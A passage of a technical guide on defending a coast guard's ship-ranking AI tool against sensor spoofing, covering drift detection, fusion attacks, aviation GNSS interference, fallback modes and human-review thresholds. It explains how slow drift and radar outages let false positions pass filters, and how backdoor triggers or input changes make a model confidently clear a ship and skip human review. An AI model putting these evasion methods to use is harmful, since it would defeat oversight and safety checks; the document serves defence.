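Fusion can tolerate at most one false sensor out of three or four, and at most two out of five. Two out of four would be too many because if two sensors consistently show a ship at 4.4 kilometres and the other two consistently show it at 9.9, the readings fit both distances equally well.

Having enough sensors is necessary but not sufficient. To tolerate q false sensors, the software must be able to work out the state after losing any 2q of them. Suppose AIS and radar measure a ship's distance, while two cameras on one mast measure only its direction. If AIS is false, three of the four sensors are accurate, but the coast guard has two conflicting distances and cannot tell which is right. Removing AIS and radar would leave no measurement of distance, so this set cannot tolerate even one false sensor. The proof also assumes a known linear model without noise. With real sensors, an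 attacker can hide a small error within the normal scatter of the readings.

### The innovation test and its blind spot

A fusion filter uses a ship's past movement as a further check. At each update, it predicts the position that a sensor should report. The difference between the report z and the prediction x⁻ is the innovation, ν. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the report:

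ν = z − x⁻

x = x⁻ + Kν

K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the filter responds to a report. The innovation test, or gate, discards a report if its innovation, the difference between the report and the prediction, is too large. If the innovation normally has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 metres, 99% of genuine reports fall within 2.58 standard deviations, or about 26 metres, of the prediction. A sudden jump of 200 metres is 20 standard deviations, so the filter rejects it.

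A slow drift gets through. Suppose that the filter takes the ship's speed from radar, that its gain is 0.2, and that a spoofer moves the reported position by an extra metre at every update. The estimate follows the false reports but lags behind them. The gap grows until the filter's correction at each update equals the drift:

0.2 × ν = 1 metre, so ν = 5 metres

An innovation of 5 metres is well inside the gate. With normal noise added, the gate rejects about 2% of the false reports, compared with 1% of genuine ones, a difference nobody would notice. After 200 updates, the reported position is wrong by 200 metres and the estimate by 196, almost the same error as if the filter had accepted the 200-metre jump.

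The gate fails because it considers each report separately. A cumulative-sum test adds up small errors in the same direction. It subtracts an allowance from each innovation, adds the result to a running total S, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

S ← max(0, S + ν − 2.5)

The allowance is 2.5 metres, and the test raises an alarm when the total S passes 100 metres. Genuine innovations average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total down. Under the drift, innovations average 5 metres, so the total rises by about 2.5 metres per update. A standard approximation gives an average of 37 updates until the alarm. The innovation also takes time to reach 5 metres, so the delay from the start of the drift is slightly over 40 updates. By then the estimate is wrong by about 40 metres instead of 196.

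The same approximation gives one false alarm per 2,100 updates on average, but a ship that reports every ten seconds sends 8,640 updates a day, and the coast guard watches 10,000 ships. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold if all of them report all day.

| Alarm threshold | Updates needed to detect the drift | Updates between false alarms | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 37 | 2,100 | 42,000 |
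| 200 m | 77 | 316,000 | 270 |
| 300 m | 117 | 47 million | 2 |

As the threshold rises, the detection delay grows only in proportion to it, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. With a threshold of 300 metres, the test still detects the drift in about 20 minutes. These figures cover drift in one direction only, and a second test for the opposite direction would double the false alarms. They also assume that errors are independent and normally distributed. Real errors often come in runs, for example when a poor view of the satellites shifts a ship's measured position for several minutes, so the coast guard should set the threshold from its own records.

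A patient attacker can introduce the drift more slowly. At 0.2 metres per update, the innovation is 1 metre, which is below the allowance. Even with the original threshold of 100 metres, the alarm then takes about 540 updates on average to sound, by which time the estimate has moved by more than 100 metres.

The threat from slow drift depends on how far the attacker needs to move the reported position. The smuggler described earlier has to move his by 12 kilometres, which would take more than 33 hours at 1 metre every ten seconds. At a more practical 20 km/h, his false position would move 56 metres between updates and fail the gate immediately. Slow drift is more useful to a crew fishing just inside a protected area, and it is most dangerous for a car. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

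Two design choices can undo this protection. If the filter estimates the ship's speed from the reported positions instead of from radar, it gradually treats the drift as real movement and the innovation shrinks towards zero. Some filters also restart from the reported position after a run of rejections, to recover a lost track. In that case, the spoofer only has to keep transmitting until the filter restarts.

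### Recent detectors for gradual spoofing

Newer detectors also look for disagreement that builds up slowly. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a detector that compares how far a car has moved according to satellite navigation and according to its own speed and heading sensors. It divides the difference by its normal variation, and a neural network then examines the size of the difference, how fast it is changing, and whether that change is speeding up.

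On two of three sets of recorded driving data, the detector achieved the best F1 scores of the models compared, 0.954 and 0.978. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked moments that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1. On one of those two sets, the detector recognised both changes from normal driving to an attack within four readings. Two examples are too few to establish a typical delay, but the approach is sound because it uses motion sensors that the satellite signal does not affect.

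*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) presents a similar check for phones and other consumer devices. The check compares the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and uses motion sensors to fill the gaps between them. At a low false alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods it was compared with. The data included real attacks on Android phones during Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the authorities jam and spoof signals so that participants can test their equipment.

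Both methods assume that the attacker does not tamper with the other sensors. Neither transfers directly to the coastal-watch tool, because Wi-Fi and mobile networks do not reach far out to sea and the coast guard cannot read a suspect ship's motion sensors. The tool's nearest equivalent is the ship's speed as measured by coastal radar, which the crew cannot change by editing a message.

### A test of fusion at sea

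The maritime system that Walter and colleagues built puts several such comparisons together. They collected radar, AIS and camera data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. A separate detection model for each source marks possible ships, called contacts, and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust the score:

- Do the other sensors that should detect the contact also report it?
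- Do the positions agree, once the software has converted radar positions into the camera's view?
- Does the size of the radar echo fit the length and width that the ship broadcasts over AIS?

Each check adds a fixed amount to the score if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails. For example, with adjustments of 0.3, a false AIS contact that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks would end at 0, since scores cannot be negative. The system does not delete the contact, so the operator can still investigate it. The size check is meant to counter the attack described earlier, in which a real buoy backs up a false AIS signal.

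Walter and colleagues compared the system against the same detection models without the checks, and against standard defences for image-recognition models. The table shows the average squared error of the confidence scores, where 0 is perfect.

| Test | Models alone | Best standard defence | With fusion checks | Reduction from fusion checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | Not tested | 0.121 | 29% |
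| Altered pixels that create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patch that creates a false object for the camera | 0.254 | 0.199 (training on examples of such patches) | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | Not tested | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | Not tested | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | Not tested | 0.444 | 29% |

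The study's summary reports a reduction of "up to 100%" for spoofing, but that result applies only to a single false signal. With three or five, most of the error remained. Walter and colleagues write that the system improves as the number of false signals grows, because it has more information to compare. It did improve from three signals to five, but it did worse with three than with one. This may be because several false signals can appear to confirm one another, as AIS and the satellite reports did in the earlier example.

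JPEG compression, which blurs fine detail in an image, reduced the error from altered pixels by 61%, far more than the fusion checks. But its results varied more, and it can erase small or distant boats. It does nothing against a false AIS message. The two defences work at different points, so a coast guard could use both, although Walter and colleagues did not test the combination.

Walter and colleagues attribute the perfect score against camera patches mainly to missing confirmation, because neither radar nor AIS showed anything where the camera reported an object. A wooden smuggling boat with its AIS switched off could look much the same, so the system could discount a real boat, a risk that the error figures only partly show. Even without an attack, the scores for real contacts varied more with the checks than without them, so the system may have marked some of them down. A tool that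 looks for smugglers should treat a contact that only one sensor reports as a reason to look again, not as evidence that nothing is there.

The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the checks. The camera patches, for example, targeted only the camera's detection model. The study also measured confidence scores rather than what an operator did, so its reductions in error do not show how many wrong decisions the system would prevent.

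### How attackers have defeated fusion

An attacker does not need to deceive most of the sensors if the filter temporarily relies on one. The gain changes with the filter's uncertainty:

K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction, R is the variance of the sensor's report, and the standard deviation of the innovation is the square root of P + R. In the earlier example, P is 20 and R is 80, which gives a gain of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10 metres. If rain hides the ship from radar for several minutes and P rises to 320, the gain rises to 0.8, the standard deviation rises to 20 metres, and the gate widens from 26 metres to 52.

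| | Radar working | Radar lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest error that passes the gate | 26 m | 52 m |
| Resulting shift in the estimate | 5 m | 41 m |

One false report can now move the estimate eight times as far. The filter is working as designed, since it should rely more on satellite positions when it has little other data. An attacker can wait for such moments or create them by jamming the radar.

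Shen and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness to attack the localisation software of self-driving cars. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the attack spoofed GPS when it could override more reliable sensors, and the resulting error was large enough to take a car off the road. Zhang and colleagues consider the need to spoof continuously the main obstacle to such attacks. An attacker following a car has to maintain a precise signal while moving, a difficulty that a crew falsifying its own AIS messages does not face.

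Cao and colleagues (2021) attacked object detection instead, using a physical object whose shape misled camera and lidar at the same time. Cameras and lidars work on different principles, but both depend on an object's shape and surface, so an attacker who controls the object can influence both sensors without transmitting a signal to either. In another attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers altered only the lidar data but chose the altered region so that lidar dominated the combined result.

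Sensors can also depend on each other in ways that a system diagram doesn't show. Lidar data from a moving car must be corrected for the car's motion during each scan, and some systems use satellite navigation to do this. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which false GPS signals distorted the lidar data through that correction and affected object detection. They doubt that the attack is practical, because it requires access to the victim's lidar data, but the lidar data in these systems still depends on GPS.

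Nagata and colleagues attacked at least two localisation programs that already combined lidar with inertial sensors, and the combination did not protect them. The study's partial remedy is to keep the inertial data separate. When the comparison described earlier raises an alarm, the software discards the lidar position and relies on inertial navigation until the attack ends. This works only for a limited time because inertial errors accumulate. Still, it shows that a sensor can be more useful as a separate check than as another input to the combined estimate.

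Other defences test whether a detected object behaves plausibly over time or compare observations from several vehicles. Researchers have also applied certification methods to camera-and-lidar fusion. These methods aim to prove that attacks up to a stated size cannot change the output. But Zhang and colleagues describe a continuing contest between attacks and defences, so designers still need to know when each sensor can dominate the combined result.

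Whenever radar loses a ship, the coastal-watch tool should record that its estimate relies only on AIS and limit how far AIS can shift the estimate until radar finds the ship again. The fallback procedure covers what the tool does after an alarm.

### Choosing sensors that fail independently

All these methods work best when an attacker has to deceive each sensor separately. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose AIS gives a false position for 5% of suspicious ships and radar does so for 1%. If the errors are independent, both are false for 0.05% of these ships, or one in 2,000. If a shared fault also corrupts both sources for another 0.5%, the total rises to 0.55%, which is eleven times as high. Making either sensor more accurate barely reduces that total.

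An attacker will look for the shared fault, so these percentages understate the risk from a capable opponent. The coast guard should list what each source depends on before deciding how much to trust its agreement with another source.

| Source | What it depends on | What could make it fail with another source |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | The ship's satellite receiver and the crew's honesty | Any other report that uses the same receiver |
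| Coastal radar | Radio echoes and the station's clock | A station clock set by satellite navigation; power and network shared with the camera |
| Camera | Visible light and accurate aim | Power and network shared with radar; a decoy that also reflects radar |
| Satellite radar | Radio echoes and the satellite's known orbit | A decoy that also deceives coastal radar |

The radar station's clock is easy to overlook. If it takes its time from satellite navigation, a nearby spoofer can shift the time on every radar reading. A ten-second error misplaces a ship moving at 20 km/h by 56 metres, more than twice the width of the gate in the earlier example. A clock that can keep accurate time for several days without satellite signals removes this dependence.

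Different sensor types help most when they don't share the weakness an attacker would exploit. Several sensors of one type can also help if they differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues note that some drone controllers contain several inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a sound that disturbs one is less likely to disturb the others. Two identical sensors would protect against a broken chip but not against that sound.

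Staff can test for hidden dependencies by disconnecting one shared component at a time. They might cut the radar station's satellite-navigation input for a day and record which sources lose accuracy and how soon. Suppliers' diagrams are a poor substitute because they rarely show where a sensor gets its time signal or which network carries its data.

The same reasoning should guide sensor purchases. A second AIS receiver on the coast would repeat the false position in the ship's message. A radio direction finder would measure where the AIS transmission came from, which the crew cannot change by editing the message. Its position estimate may be much cruder than the AIS position, but it is accurate enough to show that a ship 12 kilometres from its reported anchorage is transmitting from the wrong direction.

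## Fallback procedures when an input can no longer be trusted

When a cross-check shows that AIS and radar disagree, the coast guard needs time to find out why, and ships keep passing in the meantime. The fallback procedure covers that interval in five steps. Suppose a transmitter ashore shifts the AIS positions of every ship in one district:

1. Detect: an alarm sounds because AIS and radar positions differ by more than a kilometre for 15 ships within an hour.
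2. Isolate: the software stops using the district's AIS data for positions, rankings and future training, but keeps a copy for investigators.
3. Reduce: the tool ranks the district's ships using only radar, cameras and satellite radar.
4. Inform: the screen tells the officer what is missing. If 300 of the district's 1,000 ships are out of range of the other sources, it should list them as unranked, because "AIS degraded" would not tell the officer which ships to worry about.
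5. Restore: AIS data return to the ranking only after passing a test that the coast guard wrote beforehand.

Isolation also has to cover anything else that uses the spoofed signal, such as the radar station's clock.

### Choosing a reduced mode

| Reduced mode | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one sensor | Staff know which input is false, and the others can do the job | The remaining sensors may share the fault |
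| Use a simpler controller or rule set | The model is suspect but the inputs are sound | False inputs still produce wrong answers |
| Stop safely | Nothing gets worse while the system is idle | An attacker can force the stop |
| Work manually | There are few cases, and staff have practised | Staff fall behind or lack the skill |

Dropping one sensor usually preserves the most capability. Switching to a simpler rule set helps when the model itself is in doubt, because engineers can check a dozen fixed rules far more thoroughly than a trained network. But the rules still depend on the sensor data. A rule that flags every ship that stops at night outside the bay would miss a smuggler whose false position shows him at an anchorage inside it.

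Stopping is safe only if the situation stays safe without further action. A warehouse robot can usually halt where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a ship that cuts its engines in a narrow channel may drift aground. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and stationary driverless cars can block a street, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Smugglers also continue to sail while the coastal-watch tool is stopped.

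An attacker may also want the system to stop, as when a false wall halted Sato and colleagues' test vehicle. The fallback should therefore disable as little of the system as possible, and only in the affected district. Reading tracks manually is realistic for one district, where 1,000 tracks take about 17 hours, but not for the whole coast.

### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

Aviation offers the best evidence on fallback procedures because crews on some routes now need them regularly. An airliner's satellite receiver supplies position and time to many other systems. In a Boeing presentation, *GNSS RFI A Manufacturers’ Perspective*, Murphy (2026) explains that some of these systems check the data against other sensors, while others do little or no checking. These checks were designed to catch failed signals, and how well they work against spoofing has not been quantified.

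Many aircraft functions, including the data link that carries text messages between pilots and controllers, use the receiver's time and date without any cross-check. If the time is wrong, the system may discard those messages, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). Fuel calculations can also go wrong.

Flight computers often combine satellite positions with data from inertial sensors and ground-based radio beacons. However, *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, explains that some designs give satellite data precedence. The computer may then accept a false position, making the map wrong, even though the inertial and radio positions are still correct. EASA lists turns that the pilots did not command among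 the possible results.

The terrain warning system compares the satellite position with a stored map of the ground. If an aircraft is descending over the sea at 2,000 metres and a spoofed position places it beside a 2,500-metre mountain, the system may sound a "pull up" warning. A false position over the sea could also suppress the warning about a real mountain.

Aircraft also broadcast their positions to controllers and other aircraft through ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, so a false position can mislead people outside the cockpit. Guidance from the airline association IATA, *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), tells crews to check their location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. This works if the controller has radar, but a controller who relies on ADS-B may see the same false position and appear to confirm it.

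### How often interference affects flights

Published figures measure different things. IATA counts GPS signal losses in data from participating airlines' aircraft, while Boeing counts flights with any of several symptoms. *GNSS Interference*, from the pilot-training company FlightSafety, gives an FAA figure for spoofing reports. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка* repeats the Telegraph's counts of spoofed flights on single days. EASA (2026) lists the airspace regions most affected by either kind of interference.

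| Source | Period | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 2025, provisional | GPS signal losses | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |
| Boeing, from Murphy | June 2024 to May 2025 | Flights by monitored aircraft with any GPS symptom | 90,532 of 305,510 (30%) |
| FAA, from FlightSafety | June 2025 | Spoofing reports worldwide | 900 a day on average |
| The Telegraph, from OBOZ.UA | 1 August 2026 | Spoofed flights that day | 1,444 |
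| EASA | Seven days to 25 November 2026 | Main affected regions | 43 |

IATA's rate doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely rose in 2025. The rate does not measure spoofing separately, but IATA is developing a way to do so. The Telegraph's counts for 1 August were 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024 and 806 in 2025. These single-day counts are too few to establish a trend.

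Boeing's 30% figure is much higher than IATA's, and the wider range of symptoms explains only part of the gap. About 72% of the affected flights lost GPS, which is 21% of all monitored flights and nearly four times IATA's rate. The rest of the gap is probably because Boeing monitored long-range 777s and 787s, many of which may fly near conflict zones. The 30% figure therefore doesn't represent the risk for a typical flight.

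EASA's list relies mainly on a number in each ADS-B broadcast that indicates how far the position can be trusted. A low value suggests jamming if several aircraft in one area report it after a period of good reception. Spoofed aircraft may still report a high value, so EASA also looks for physically impossible speeds and checks incident reports.

### What the FAA tells crews to do

The FAA released version 1.1 of its *GPS/GNSS Interference Resource Guide* in March 2026. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, describes it as heavily revised and recommends it even to readers of the first edition. Ryan summarises the procedures in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. They broadly follow the five steps.

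Crews detect interference mainly by noticing contradictions, such as a clock that jumps, two positions that disagree, a moving map that behaves oddly, or a false terrain warning. They usually notice jamming quickly because systems lose the signal, but spoofing can take longer to recognise. EASA notes that no specific cockpit alert distinguishes the two. A planned German device called JASPER would warn crews of suspected jamming or spoofing on the electronic tool they already use for charts and documents, but it would not remove the interference. Its developers presented their first-phase results in October, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026).

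Isolation is sometimes impossible because, according to FAA slides, crews may be unable to identify a false signal or deselect it. Where the aircraft permits it, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) advises crews to deselect GPS and switch the aircraft's clock to internal time. It also tells pilots to set a mechanical watch before departure as an inexpensive backup that transmitters cannot alter.

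For the reduced mode, the FAA guide tells crews to check their position against non-satellite sources and to use an independent time reference. After a suspected event, they should favour approaches guided by ground-based radio where available. Murphy recommends relying on inertial sensors only for outages of limited duration.

The backups have to work before the flight enters the affected area. EASA tells airlines to confirm that the equipment backing up satellite navigation is in service, and that substitutes for other broken equipment do not need satellite signals. It makes an exception for one flight if the aircraft has to reach a repair station.

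Crews inform the controller as soon as they suspect interference and file a written report after landing. FlightSafety also advises pilots to read the notices of planned military tests, which can affect aircraft up to 400 nautical miles (about 740 kilometres) away. It recommends that they identify nearby airports that remain usable without GPS and stay above the minimum safe altitude except during take-off and landing.

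### Why the effects can outlast the interference

An aircraft can leave the affected area with false data still in its systems. Boeing uses its GPS Event Monitor to measure how often this happens. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor as a report that runs in the aircraft's maintenance function. It logs each symptom and the aircraft's location at the time, and Boeing combines the logs to study the effects across the fleet. The data in Murphy's presentation come from 886 aircraft and 37 operators.

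About 92% of the affected flights recovered before landing, but roughly 7,200 landed with a problem. Aircraft recovered from GPS loss in 94% of cases and from position errors in 88%, but from time or date errors in only 77%, with rates ranging from 45% to 93% depending on the receiver. Murphy cautions against using these figures to rank the receivers, because the receivers encountered different kinds of interference.

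A receiver that has been jammed mainly has to find the satellites again, but one that has been spoofed may also have stored a false time or position and passed it to other equipment. A receiver with the wrong date may search for the wrong satellites or reject genuine data as out of date. An inertial system that corrects itself with satellite positions can adopt the false position and keep using it after the genuine signal returns.

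In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. At 800 km/h, an aircraft covers 400 kilometres in that time, so it can begin its approach to land far from any transmitter with its navigation still impaired. IFALPA warns that problems can also appear on a later flight, and tells crews to record suspected interference in the technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

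A receiver that displays a position again has not necessarily recovered. GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) lists corrupted receivers that appear normal among its concerns. The position and time both need to agree with independent sources, and someone should also check the systems that received the false data. Boeing is working separately to make satellite receivers, terrain warning systems and combined inertial systems more resistant to spoofing, since correcting the receiver alone would solve only part of the problem.

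### When crews stop believing terrain warnings

A "pull up" warning normally requires an immediate climb, and EASA reports that false ones have led to steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew that climbs because of a false warning may get less help avoiding another aircraft.

Ignoring the warning is dangerous too. According to the FAA's slides, spoofing can trigger the same terrain alert repeatedly, and crews cannot mute it or turn it down. They have to ignore it or carry out the evasive manoeuvre. Suppose crews on one route hear 50 terrain warnings in a year, and 49 are false. If they ignore all 50, they will be right 49 times but may fly into terrain the other time. IFALPA warns that a pilot who has heard false warnings may be tempted to disregard a real one later. According to RNT Foundation's *Updated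 GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the FAA guide lists mistrust of flight deck systems among the possible effects on pilots. There appear to be no public figures on how often crews have ignored a genuine warning for this reason.

Some crews can switch off the system's terrain look-ahead function, even though they cannot mute its voice alerts. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup advises switching it off only with approval. This stops false alerts but also real ones, and if the crew forgets to switch the function back on, they will lack its protection after the spoofing ends.

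EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) tells helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning as real. This is good advice for a warning that the navigation data may be unreliable, because switching to a backup usually has little downside. It is harder to apply to repeated orders to climb, because each response carries risk.

The coastal-watch tool could create the same problem. If spoofing shifts 700 ships in a district and the tool issues a mismatch alert for each one, officers would learn to dismiss them all. The tool should instead issue one district-wide warning, show that individual alerts are suspended, and turn them back on automatically when AIS returns to service.

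### The King Air accident of May 2026

On 14 May 2026, a Beechcraft King Air C90 air ambulance struck a mountain on its way to Ruidoso, New Mexico. The two pilots and two flight nurses died. The US military was jamming GPS in the area and had notified pilots in advance. The accident investigators' account, in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), runs as follows:

- At about midnight, the crew told the controller that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. They later asked to use the airport's ground-based instrument landing system.
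- At about 00:05, the control centre contacted the military to stop the jamming.
- At 00:08, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller then cleared them for a visual approach, in which pilots navigate by sight. It was a moonless night, and mountains up to 10,201 feet high lay between them and the airport.
- At about 00:10, the centre told the military that it could resume jamming.
- At about 00:15, the aircraft hit the ground at an elevation of about 9,950 feet.

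Weitering (2026) notes in *NTSB Prelim Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* that the report does not link any factor to the aircraft's collision with the mountain, and that a final report usually follows within two years. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), however, states that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability. The crew reported losing GPS, but that does not establish that the loss contributed to the collision, which happened during a visual approach. A tracking device on board recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, so the jamming did not disable every receiver on the aircraft.

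Whatever the investigators conclude, planners should check everything a backup depends on, and the people who may need it should practise using it. The airport's instrument approach charts prohibited both procedures without a local altimeter setting, and its automated weather system was out of service, so the ground-based approach may not have been a usable backup that night. The crew of another aircraft that had lost GPS struggled to identify a ground-based navigation aid and needed extra help from the controller.

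### A fallback table for the coastal-watch tool

This table applies the five steps to the coastal-watch tool. The numbers in the table are invented, and a real coast guard would base them on its own records.

| Event | Entry condition | Permitted actions | Time limit | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of AIS in a district | AIS and radar differ by over 1 km for at least 10 ships in an hour, or half the ships on radar stop sending AIS | Rank ships from the other three sources; mark AIS positions as unverified; list unranked ships; send patrols only to contacts that another source confirms | 72 hours | For 24 hours, AIS and radar agree within 500 m for 95% of ships; AIS shows a patrol boat at its independently measured position; station clocks match a clock that does not use satellites |
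| Loss of two independent sources | Two sources fail, or staff can no longer trust them | Stop ranking the district; show each remaining source separately; patrol fixed routes; ask an aircraft to confirm contacts | 12 hours | At least three independent sources pass the position and clock checks for 12 hours; the district then moves to the mode for one missing source |
| Withdrawal of the model | Lineage records link the model to bad data, or testers find a working trigger | Return to an earlier model with a clean record; if none exists, use fixed rules, officers' judgement and two random inspections a day | 30 days | A new model passes the accuracy and trigger tests and a two-week parallel run; someone outside the development team approves it |

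A single ship whose AIS position disagrees with radar should not trigger the first mode. Its crew may be falsifying the position, so the officer should look at that ship while AIS stays in use for the others.

The tool stops ranking after it loses two sources because it has no third source to settle a disagreement between the remaining two. The time limit is short because a ship travelling at 20 km/h covers 240 km in 12 hours and could cross the whole district uninspected.

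The third mode depends on staffing. If the fixed rules flag 120 ships a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the work takes 20 hours, or three officers' shifts. Reviewing 500 ships a day would take about 11 officers. The coast guard should test the rules on old tracks and adjust them to the staff it has. The random inspections make it harder for a smuggler who has learned the rules to be sure of avoiding a patrol.

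When the time limit on a fallback mode expires, a named commander decides whether to extend the mode, bring in more patrols or cover a smaller area. A distrusted input must never return to service just because the time limit has expired.

The exit tests are harder to meet than the entry conditions. Suppose a spoofer transmits for ten minutes every hour. If the tool restored AIS after 30 clean minutes, it would be using AIS again each time the next transmission began, up to 24 times a day. Requiring 24 clean hours prevents this, but it also lets the spoofer keep AIS out of service by transmitting for only four hours a day. The coast guard can tolerate that for a while because the tool can still produce a ranking from the other three sources, and each transmission gives investigators another chance to locate the transmitter.

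## Setting the threshold for human review

The fallback modes apply to a whole district or a whole model. On an ordinary day, the coast guard also has to decide which of the 10,000 individual tracks an officer should examine and which the tool can handle alone. A first version of the threshold can be based on the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Deriving the limits from costs

Suppose the tool estimates, for each ship, the probability p that it deserves inspection. It can then clear the ship, issue an alert that proposes a patrol, or send the track to an officer for review. Suppose also that a missed ship costs 500 units, a false alert 10 and a three-minute review 1, and that the reviewing officer never makes a mistake. The expected costs are:

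Clear: 500p

Alert: 10(1 − p)

Review: 1

Clearing a ship has the lowest expected loss when 500p is less than 1, or p is below 0.002. Raising an alert has the lowest expected loss when 10(1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 0.9. An officer reviews every ship in between. For example, when p is 0.005, the expected loss is 2.5 for clearing the ship, 9.95 for raising an alert and 1 for a review.

The lower limit of 0.002 is the average ship's probability of deserving inspection, because 20 ships in 10,000 deserve it. The tool may clear a ship only if it looks safer than average.

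This is a version of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard form for two classes, in which every error has a penalty of 1 and a review has a penalty of c. The software decides alone only if p is below c or above 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form in which the review penalty varies from case to case. If a ship at the edge of radar range takes ten minutes to review instead of three, the limits for that ship become 0.67% and 67%.

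The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact ones in practice. The tool only has to place each ship on the correct side of a limit, but whether it does so is hard to check at the lower limit, 0.2%. Near that limit, one ship in 500 deserves inspection, so finding 20 of them would take about 10,000 inspections. The coast guard carries out 7,300 a year, nearly all on ships at the top of the ranking. It should treat 0.2% as a starting point and adjust it as evidence comes in.

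### How reviewer error moves the limits

Real officers make mistakes. If they miss a share m of the ships that deserve inspection and wrongly flag a share f of the others, a review costs

1 + 500mp + 10f(1 − p)

| Reviewer | Clear below | Alert above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.2% | 90% |
| Misses 10%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.33% | 14% |
| Misses 40%, wrongly flags 5% | 0.5% | 4% |

The upper limit falls more than the lower limit rises. For a ship with a 50% chance of deserving inspection, an immediate alert has an average loss of 5. Review by an officer who misses one in ten ships that deserve inspection has an average loss of about 26, because the officer will sometimes persuade the coast guard not to send a patrol it should have sent. The lower limit rises because a review is less useful if it may miss the ship anyway. If officers missed about 85% of the ships that deserve inspection,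 no ship would be worth reviewing.

Managers often respond to doubts about a tool by sending more of its output to people for review. These figures support more review only if the reviewers are good at the task, and the coast guard has to measure how good they are.

### Modelling the reviewer's skill

Learning to defer goes further than Chow's rule by estimating how well the reviewer would do on each case. Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), they argued that deferring whenever a model has low confidence ignores the person who then has to decide. For each case, training tries to reduce the loss

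(1 − s) · M + s · (H + γ)

Here s is 1 if the software passes the case to a person and 0 if it does not. M is 1 if the model would be wrong, H is 1 if the person would be wrong, and γ is a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

Suppose the model has an 8% chance of error on both a fishing boat and a refrigerated cargo ship, so a rule based on its confidence would treat them alike. Officers are wrong about 3% of such fishing boats and 12% of such cargo ships, and γ, the loss added by each review, is 0.02. Reviewing the fishing boat has an expected loss of 0.05, which is lower than the model's 0.08, so an officer should review it. Reviewing the cargo ship has an expected loss of 0.14, so the software should decide that case without review.

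*Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes the simplest way to build this, which is to train the main model, train a second model to predict the person's errors, and compare the main model's probability of error with the person's for each case. The main model then learns nothing about the person. Training the two models together lets the main model focus on the ships that officers tend to get wrong.

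The coast guard would struggle to find the training data. Its inspection records show how often officers sent a patrol unnecessarily, but contain little information about the ships that officers wrongly dismissed, because nobody boarded them. The coast guard would have to plant test tracks among the ones officers review to learn how often they wrongly dismiss a ship.

Attackers can also target the rule that assigns cases. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to an input can send a case to a less suitable reviewer, or to one the attacker has chosen. In its example, a medical system pays specialists per case, and an attacker steers work to a partner. A smuggler who had bribed one duty officer would have a stronger motive to steer cases. The paper proposes a training method that resists small changes, but a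 position false by 12 kilometres is not a small change. Assigning cases at random among qualified officers is a cruder defence against bribery, and it gives up some of the benefit of matching cases to skills.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide under attack

All of these rules assume that the model's confidence will usually be low in cases it gets wrong, but an attacker can cause errors that the model makes with high confidence. The smuggler who falsifies his position to show an ordinary anchorage gives the model a track that looks harmless, so the model scores it at, say, 0.05% and the tool clears it. A backdoor has the same effect on an accurate track, since the trigger turns cause the model to classify it as ordinary with high confidence. In both cases the score falls well below the lower limit, so no officer reviews the case.

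The score is really the probability that the ship deserves inspection if its track is true. Allowing for false tracks gives

p′ = (1 − t)p + tq

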